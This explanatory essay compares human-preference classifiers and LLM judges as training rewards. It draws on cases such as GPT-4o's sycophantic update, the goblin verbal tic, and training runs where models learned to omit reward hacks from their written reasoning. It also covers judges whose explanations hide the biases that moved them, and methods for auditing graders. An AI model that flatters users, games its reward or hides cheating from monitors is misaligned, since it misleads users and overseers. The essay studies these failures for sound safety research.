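Google has described its mix of preference classifiers and judges most clearly. For Gemini 2.5, its main model family in 2025, the reward came from two graders. The Data Reward Model was trained on human feedback, often comparisons of several answers to the same prompt. The Critic was a prompted model that graded answers against rubrics. The Critic needed no new data, and staff could revise its rubric offline. To improve the Data Reward Model, Google had to collect new answers and have people assess them. Google didn't say how much weight each grader had or what happened when they disagreed.

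Google previously relied more on the preference classifier. *Gemma* (2024) describes a reward function for the open-weight Gemma models that was fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, "similarly to Gemini". The developers also used a judge, but only to compare the trained policies with baseline models, which helped them choose settings and limit reward hacking. By Gemini 2.5, a judge supplied part of the reward.

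*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the questions the company considers when it chooses reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The choice of signals and their weights shape the final model, but OpenAI doesn't give the weights or say which signals come from judges. Its clearest public description of a judge is in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which explains that a model with access to OpenAI's written safety policies scored answers during the training of o1, an early reasoning model.

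Anthropic names its training methods but doesn't describe the graders behind them. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, it lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, which means Claude acts as a judge. Anthropic doesn't say whether it still fits a classifier to these rankings, as it did in 2022.

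Chinese laboratories have published more detail. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three rewards for general tasks. Fixed rules score whatever a program can check. An older Qwen model scores answers against a reference answer where one exists. A classifier trained on human preference data gives every other answer a single numerical score.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, learned helpfulness from a classifier whose labels came from another model, DeepSeek-V3. It compared each pair of answers four times, with their order varied at random, and the developers kept the 66,000 pairs that showed a clear difference. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to reward length. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the developers used the preference reward only in the final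 400, because longer training against it led to reward hacking. The overoptimisation curve therefore also appears in a commercial model.

DeepSeek had moved towards judges by December 2025, when it described a generative reward model for V3.2 that applied a separate rubric to each general prompt. Its V4 policy grades its own answers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) also compares its own answers, using written rubrics. Moonshot first taught K2 to judge with preference data, then kept updating it on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgement would improve along with its answers.

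| Model | Signal based on people's choices | Signal based on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Classifier | Prompted critic with rubrics |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Users' ratings | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4 | Human feedback, form not disclosed | Constitutional AI, current form not disclosed |
| Qwen3 | Classifier | Prompted model with a reference answer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None described for helpfulness | Classifier fitted to DeepSeek-V3's verdicts |
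| Kimi K2 | Preference data used to prepare the judge | The model itself, with rubrics |

These disclosures show a trend towards judges, but that is weak evidence that judges work better. Judges are cheaper to set up and quicker to change, and a company may adopt one for those reasons alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

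The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if both graders' scores stay the same. Suppose a user writes that they ate rice left out overnight, felt fine, and have concluded that it's safe. One answer politely corrects them and another agrees. The primary signal scores the correction 0.4 higher, and the user-feedback signal scores the agreement 0.6 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction's combined score is 0.20 higher. If the two signals have equal weight, the agreement's combined score is 0.10 higher, and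 training starts to favour it.

This is the clearest known failure of a deployed reward signal drawn from human approval, but it is weaker evidence against preference classifiers in general. Users could rate only the answers they received, so OpenAI presumably trained a model to predict their ratings of new ones, though it doesn't describe such a model. Its labels would also be unusual, because hired raters compare two answers to somebody else's question, often with guidelines, while users rate a single answer to their own question and may well be the people it flatters. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what produced the primary reward signal either. If that was a classifier trained on ordinary comparisons, it was limiting the damage done by the presumed model of user ratings.

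User ratings were only one suspected cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In some cases, a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its later explanation an early assessment, and neither statement reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

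OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users received the new model, and those users seemed to like it. These tests could hardly have caught the problem, because one of the things they measured was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. The gold grader in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment failed for much the same reason, since it shared the weaknesses of the judge it was checking, though in OpenAI's case the shared weakness was in the people giving feedback.

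The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the quantitative results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will treat such problems as grounds to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative.

A judge might have caught the sycophancy, because the Model Spec already discouraged it and a judge can be given that rule. But somebody has to put the rule into the judge's instructions, and OpenAI hadn't turned it into a launch test. Moonshot did write a related rule for Kimi K2, whose rubrics forbid opening an answer with compliments to the user. The same rubrics penalise hedging and disclaimers, and Moonshot acknowledges that they may therefore favour confident answers to questions that have no certain one. A user who asks whether rice is safe to eat could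 be worse off with false confidence than with flattery.

### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small preference in a reward signal led its models to mention goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in their investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase caused little alarm until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

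ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness explain some of the difference.

The reward explains more of it. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style favoured those with the words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. That figure shows how widespread the preference was but not how strong. Even a weak preference could have been enough, since an algorithm like GRPO can magnify a tiny bonus for mentioning a goblin when the answers are otherwise about equally good, though OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used. The comparison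 also can't show that the grader was responding to the words themselves, since answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate text directly, so the habit could continue without the reward.

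GPT-5.5 shows how hard this is to stop. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI had by then withdrawn the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to keep the creatures out.

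OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader was a judge or a classifier, so the case isn't evidence for or against either one. A judge with the Nerdy instructions as its rubric could have scored mentions of goblins as playful. A classifier could have learned to reward them from examples of the style that happened to contain goblins. Either way, removing the reward was only part of the repair. A judge's rubric can be edited quickly, but the edit wouldn't remove what the old rubric rewarded from the data used to train later models.

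### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning to check whether a model is cheating. If a grader also reads it and lowers the score when it mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

In October 2026 Google published measurements of what happened in a training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

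| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The second row suggests that the model was cheating more by the end of training, although the first row alone would suggest that training had mostly stopped the cheating. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the 61% fall came from the model using fewer words about its hacks, and much less of it came from openly discussed hacks becoming rarer.

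Unlike the two OpenAI cases, Google's had a comparison: a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, in which the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning changed what the model wrote, but not that it caused the rise in hacking, which could have happened anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not hold for released models.

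Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of deployed models to the reward function during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training.

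Nobody has published a measurement like Google's for these models, so the effect is unknown, and a grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but it doesn't think these accidents are the main reason. It suspects that the models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, which the grader is supposed to read, and that the resulting habits carry over to the reasoning. It also points out that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on the reasoning being informative.

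The larger fault should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of the grader's inputs contained reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 examples would contain any is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller fault. To catch that one, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

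None of these accounts makes clear whether the grader was a judge or a classifier, and either can receive text that it shouldn't. The damage might be greater with a judge instructed to look for cheating, because an admission in the model's reasoning would be the easiest evidence to find. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues anticipated this and hid o1's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning, so that training wouldn't encourage the model to write deceptive reasoning.

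### From single cases to rates

These cases establish that such failures happen, and the published detail makes some of the mechanisms fairly clear, but we can't tell from them how often the failures occur. Each became public because a developer investigated it and chose to publish, so a company that does neither wouldn't appear here. OpenAI appears twice above, which may be due more to its willingness to publish than to its reward signals. Sycophancy and goblins are also errors that users can see, whereas a grader's slight preference for plausible but wrong medical advice could go unnoticed for much longer.

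Outside testing has measured how often models cheat, but those rates can't be linked to a type of grader. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested current models in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and Moonshot's models were among the worst.

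These figures may reflect factors other than Moonshot's judge. Moonshot has said that Kimi K2 graded its own answers, but the tested models are newer than K2, and the developers differ in their training tasks, data and efforts to remove cheats. Much of the cheating that agents learn may also come from tasks where a program gives the reward, without a judge or classifier. OpenAI, which has the lowest rate, has disclosed less about its graders than Moonshot has.

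Linking a behaviour to a reward signal requires measurements from inside the training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a method that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A developer with the records of a run like the GPT-4o update could try to estimate how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings and how much from the other changes. Outsiders can't, because they don't have the model's answers during training or the reward scores those answers received.

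## How well each signal can be audited

To audit a grader, a developer has to find out what it rewards, explain why an answer got its score, correct any fault, and confirm that the correction changed nothing else. A developer can read a judge's instructions and its reasons, while a classifier gives only a number. This may be less of an advantage for judges than it seems, because researchers have often found that the instructions and reasons are a poor match for what judges actually do.

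### Explaining a single score

Suppose a judge gives the smell-test answer a high mark and writes that the advice is practical. The developer can rely on this explanation only if it is consistent with the mark, is sound, and identifies what actually led to the mark.

In their study of judgment quality, Zhang and colleagues measured how well judges' explanations fitted their verdicts, using gpt-oss-120b to decide whether each explanation supported its verdict. Explanations fitted True or False verdicts better than ratings from 0 to 10 in seven of eight settings. They also fitted better in seven of eight when the judge wrote them after the verdict rather than before. This second result is a reason not to treat a good fit as strong evidence of how the judge decided, because an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it and only has to be compatible with it.

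A judge's critique can be unsound even when its verdict is correct. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that a correct verdict came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge. In one case, a model compared two accounts of the French Revolution, called both factually correct, and chose the same one as the human annotator, but for its structure. The annotator had rejected the other account for its historical errors. A model that judges this way could easily choose a well-structured account that contains errors.

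Critiques can still help in checking verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always flawed too, so a sound critique is good evidence for a correct verdict. But sound critiques can be hard to recognise. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and asked language models which were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged about 73% of them correctly, GPT-5 mini about 49% and GPT-4o mini about 27%. When the models could compare each critique's main points with a human critique of the same pair, those figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer can't simply rely on another model to check a judge's reasons.

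The last requirement is that the explanation names what moved the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapping the labels. In one test, a label dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. If a judge chooses the first answer more often when it has the newer date, the date must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. These are the results for 100 pairs of creative writing:

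| Judge | Shift towards the answer labelled 2025 (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

A candid judge would have to mention the date only when it decided the outcome. But the date shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points and the model never mentioned it, so its explanations can't be complete. On factual questions, where a newer explanation might reasonably deserve more trust, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date about half the time. GPT-4o never mentioned it on those questions, although its choices shifted by 30 points. The judges also preferred answers labelled as the work of an expert to those labelled as human, and human to AI, but almost never acknowledged this in their explanations. *The Silent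 Judge* (2025) had earlier reported the same omission in two judges.

These are older models, and the prompt asked for a choice followed by a brief reason, so the judges probably wrote the reason after choosing. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict might reveal more. But an auditor reading the kind of explanation that many developers collect would miss most of this bias.

A classifier gives a score without a reason, but a developer can change the answer and score it again. If deleting a sentence about smell lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.5, that sentence added 0.7 to that answer's score. This identifies a cause of the score but gives no justification for it. The same procedure works on a judge, and it is better evidence of what affected the score than the judge's explanation.

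Looking inside the model might eventually give a fuller explanation. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) trained a probe, a small model that reads a judge's internal activations, to predict when the judge is wrong. The probe predicted errors, but the results don't show whether it detected correctness or only what the judge believed, because the two usually matched in the training data. They differ when a judge is confidently wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help. A probe that tracks belief would find nothing unusual in a judge that sincerely trusts the smell test. Probing also requires the model's weights, which a developer has for a classifier it trained itself but not for a judge rented from another company.

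### Finding what a grader rewards

A rubric shows what the developer asked for, and a careful reader can notice what is missing. The rice rubric, for example, has nothing about length or invented facts. Omissions like these matter even when the judge applies every criterion well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it disagreed. Training had made answers more complete and better at meeting criteria that only require some content to be present, but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

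An auditor also can't tell from the rubric how a particular judge will read it. In the same paper, weak judges gave credit to answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion, treated implied content as stated, and accepted content that was only loosely on topic.

The numbers in a rubric can affect a judge independently of the meanings assigned to them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the scale, so that the number for the best answer became the number for the worst. A judge that follows the instructions should reach the same verdicts once its scores are converted back. None of the seven judges did so fully, though some came much closer than others. The paper compared each judge's disagreement after the reversal with its disagreement between two identical runs, so randomness doesn't explain the result. Running the judge in both directions and averaging the converted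 scores reduced the problem without lowering agreement with people, but it requires twice as many calls.

A classifier has no text to read, so a developer has to discover its preferences from its scores. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a method called REFORM that searches for answers the classifier gets wrong. To find bad answers that score too high, it starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad answers by design. At each step, the search looks at that model's most likely next words and favours those that raise the classifier's score, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find good answers that score too low, it uses a model trained on the normal preferences and favours words that lower the score. Each result counts as a failure if it reverses the original order:

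score of the new good answer < score of the original bad answer

score of the new bad answer > score of the original good answer

Pathmanathan and Huang compared this search with random edits and with a 2025 method by Jiang and colleagues, in which a language model rewrites answers to change a named attribute. Those methods could also find bad answers that scored too high, but they did poorly at finding good answers that scored too low. However, the attribute method shows the developer which attribute was changed. If making an answer more formal reverses the ranking, the developer learns that formality can affect the classifier's scores, which a list of failures doesn't show directly.

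REFORM's search is practical because classifiers take little compute to run. With ten candidate words at each step, a 200-word answer requires 2,000 scores. A developer could run the same search against a judge, but each score would take far more compute.

However, the search can't reveal the raters' own mistakes, such as trusting the smell test, because the model that supplies the good answers learned from the same kind of preference data as the classifier. Finding a fault also doesn't show that a policy will exploit it, since that depends partly on how much the policy is exposed to the fault during training.

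### Comparing outputs with and without a feature

A developer can also look for a grader's preferences in the records of a training run. Each prompt has several scored answers, and on some prompts only some of the answers contain a given feature, such as a certain word. The comparison is then:

preference for the feature = average over prompts of (mean score with the feature − mean score without it)

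Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for differences in difficulty between prompts. The method needs only the answers and their scores, so it works equally well for judges and classifiers. OpenAI used it to trace the creature words to the reward for the Nerdy personality, which stood out immediately among the reward signals it checked.

Answers with the feature may also differ in other ways, as the goblin answers may have. Adding the feature to an answer that lacks it, and changing nothing else, isolates its effect. Marioriyad and colleagues made the same kind of controlled comparison with judges by swapping labels.

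Either version can report a preference that is only due to chance, especially when a developer checks many features. Zang and colleagues designed their audit to guard against this. An alteration with no systematic effect is as likely to raise the grader's confidence as to lower it, so they flip the signs of the changes at random many times and count how often the average fall is as large as the one they observed. Ten such tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent, so they also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the faults reported. A developer checking thousands of words for another like "goblin" would need such a correction even more.

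Zang and colleagues also require a fault to exceed a minimum size that the developer chooses. With enough data, even a trivial preference becomes statistically significant. The right minimum is hard to choose for a training reward, though, because GRPO can magnify small preferences.

### Correcting the fault

A developer can correct a judge by adding a sentence to its instructions, but one sentence can change more verdicts than the developer intended. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the answers and criteria fixed and adding one instruction about evidence. The strict version told the judge to count a requirement as met only if the answer showed it directly, while the lenient version also allowed requirements that the answer as a whole reasonably supported. They then measured how consistent the verdicts were across the strict, lenient and original instructions.

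In seven of eight settings, verdicts were most stable when the judge gave them before its critique. Assessing a whole rubric in one call made verdicts less stable in six of eight. Ratings appeared more stable than True or False verdicts in seven of eight settings, but the measure favours ratings because it counts a change from True to False as complete disagreement and a change from 6 to 7 out of 10 as 90% agreement.

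Changing a judge's underlying model can alter its verdicts even if the instructions stay the same. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study with 30 cases, compared two language models on questions that their source material only partly answered. With a Claude Haiku model as judge, one model led by 0.10. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08, so the lead disappeared. The stronger judge found many more unsupported additions in both models' answers. The original lead was barely significant, so this is a fragile example. Still, if a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the reward can change without anyone editing the rubric. Developers can avoid this by using a judge whose weights they hold or a classifier they have trained themselves.

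Some of a judge's faults can't be corrected with a written instruction, because the developer can't describe in advance how the judge should balance competing qualities. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains judges on the short reasons annotators gave for their choices. When a judge is trained only on verdicts, the reward for a wrong verdict doesn't show whether the judge chose the wrong criterion or misapplied the right one.

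Their method uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher is given the annotator's reason, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In one story-writing example, the student was about to judge the answers on originality, but the annotator's reason had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher's probabilities shifted towards criteria such as correctness. Words that name or define criteria made up 16.7% of the judges' text but accounted for 44.4% of the difference between teacher and student, so much of the correction changed which criterion the judge chose. On subjective tasks, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained only on verdicts.

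Training the judge on written reasons makes it better, but the developer can no longer change it with a quick edit. They have to collect the reasons, retrain the model and test it again, much as with a classifier.

REFORM corrects a classifier by finding its failures and adding them to the training data with the right labels. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for failures only among the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which the classifier ranked correctly with the most confidence. This gave them about 2,100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 3,800 from a safety dataset called Beavertails. Earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. After retraining from scratch on the original and new pairs together, the classifiers lost less accuracy on average when the researchers padded answers with extra words, repeated harmful phrases, or capitalised or misspelled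 harmful words.

The method labeled the new pairs itself, because human labels would have cost too much. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest using the same search to choose pairs for people to label. That would also help with the blind spot described above, if the raters were better informed than the original ones.

### Confirming that nothing else changed

Pathmanathan and Huang report that their corrected classifiers kept their accuracy on ordinary answers. They tested this on 512 examples from each dataset, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of three or four percentage points, and a small drop in accuracy could go unnoticed. Such a drop would not be surprising, since the paraphrase penalty in *reWordBench* lowered accuracy on unaltered chat items by about three points.

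Retraining can change every score a classifier gives, so the developer has to look for side effects everywhere. A grader that is fixed and takes little compute to run is most useful for this check. The developer can keep a million old answers, score them with the old and new versions, and inspect the groups where the ranking changed. The comparison should use rankings or gaps between scores, because retraining may shift the overall level of the scores.

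The side effects of editing a judge's rubric depend on whether the judge assesses each criterion in a separate call. If it does, editing one criterion leaves the prompts for the others unchanged, so their verdicts can change only through randomness. Retraining a classifier offers no comparable guarantee. If the judge receives the whole rubric at once, an edit to one criterion can affect its verdict on another, and a new general instruction can affect them all. Separate calls use more compute, but they make corrections much easier to contain.

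The developer also needs to know how often the judge's verdict changes when nothing else has. If 5% of verdicts change between identical runs and 9% change after an edit, most of the changes may be unrelated to the edit. Zhang and colleagues measured this by judging each answer five times, and found that assessing all the criteria together also made repeated verdicts less consistent in seven of eight settings.

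### Checking against known answers

The comparisons above can show that a feature raises a grader's score, but determining whether it should requires independent evidence about which answers are right. The simplest source is a set of questions whose answer key is withheld from the grader.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* built this check into training. The reward for each answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy was a judge's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct, and the researchers compared those rewards with the answer key on all 25,600 answers in each run. Throughout the 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the judge was slightly too strict and the policy hadn't found a way to raise its reward without improving. If it had, the reward would have risen faster than its accuracy, and the developer could have stopped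 the run.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the same kind of check exposed a policy that gave one invented sentence in answer to 590 of 718 questions held out from training. The policy had been trained without a penalty on distance from its starting version. The judge rewarded the invented sentence, so a developer watching only the judge's scores would have seen a successful run. This happened in one of three such runs, so a single clean run would not have ruled out the failure.

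The paper also shows how an accuracy figure can mislead. The policies could leave questions unanswered, and when training included the penalty, 95% of the improvement in accuracy on answered questions came from changes in which questions the policy answered. Only 5% came from better answers. Learning when not to answer is valuable, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the judge had taught the policy new facts.

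A judge can also measure a property correctly while the policy gets no better at its task. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Their reward depended on faithfulness, meaning how well the passages supported each sentence. Sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as sentences they copied, so copying was the easiest way to raise the reward. If a user asks whether a particular rice dish is still safe to eat, a model could copy accurate sentences about bacteria without answering the question.

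Every standard training method in the study raised the faithfulness reward, but two judges comparing whole answers didn't prefer any of the resulting policies to the untrained model. The paper's own reward gives credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add something to the question. The judges rated the policy trained on it about level with the untrained model and above all the others. They gave only a second opinion, though, and could have missed errors themselves. Scoring the same policies on questions with known answers would be a stronger test, because a copied passage would get no credit unless it led to the right answer.

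Faithfulness scores can also penalise good answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tested RAGAS, a standard faithfulness measure, on 20 answers. RAGAS agreed with a human verdict on 15, while the study's own judge agreed on 19. RAGAS counts a statement like "I don't have that information" as unsupported, even when it is the right response.

Letters of condolence have no answer key, so independent evidence must come from people, who can read only a small share of the answers. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines judges' verdicts on every item with human labels on about 5 to 15% of them, chosen at random (500 to 1,500 labels in its simulations). Its estimates stayed valid when the judges were biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82, and when every judge's verdicts pointed the wrong way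 on the same 8% of items. The estimates are valid because of the random selection, and better judges only reduce the number of human labels needed.

The same approach would work with a classifier's scores in place of the judges' verdicts. However, it estimates how good the answers are overall and can miss a rare exploit. If 10 of 10,000 answers contain one, a uniform 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. A developer looking for new exploits would do better to also read the highest-scoring answers, since training will make those more common.
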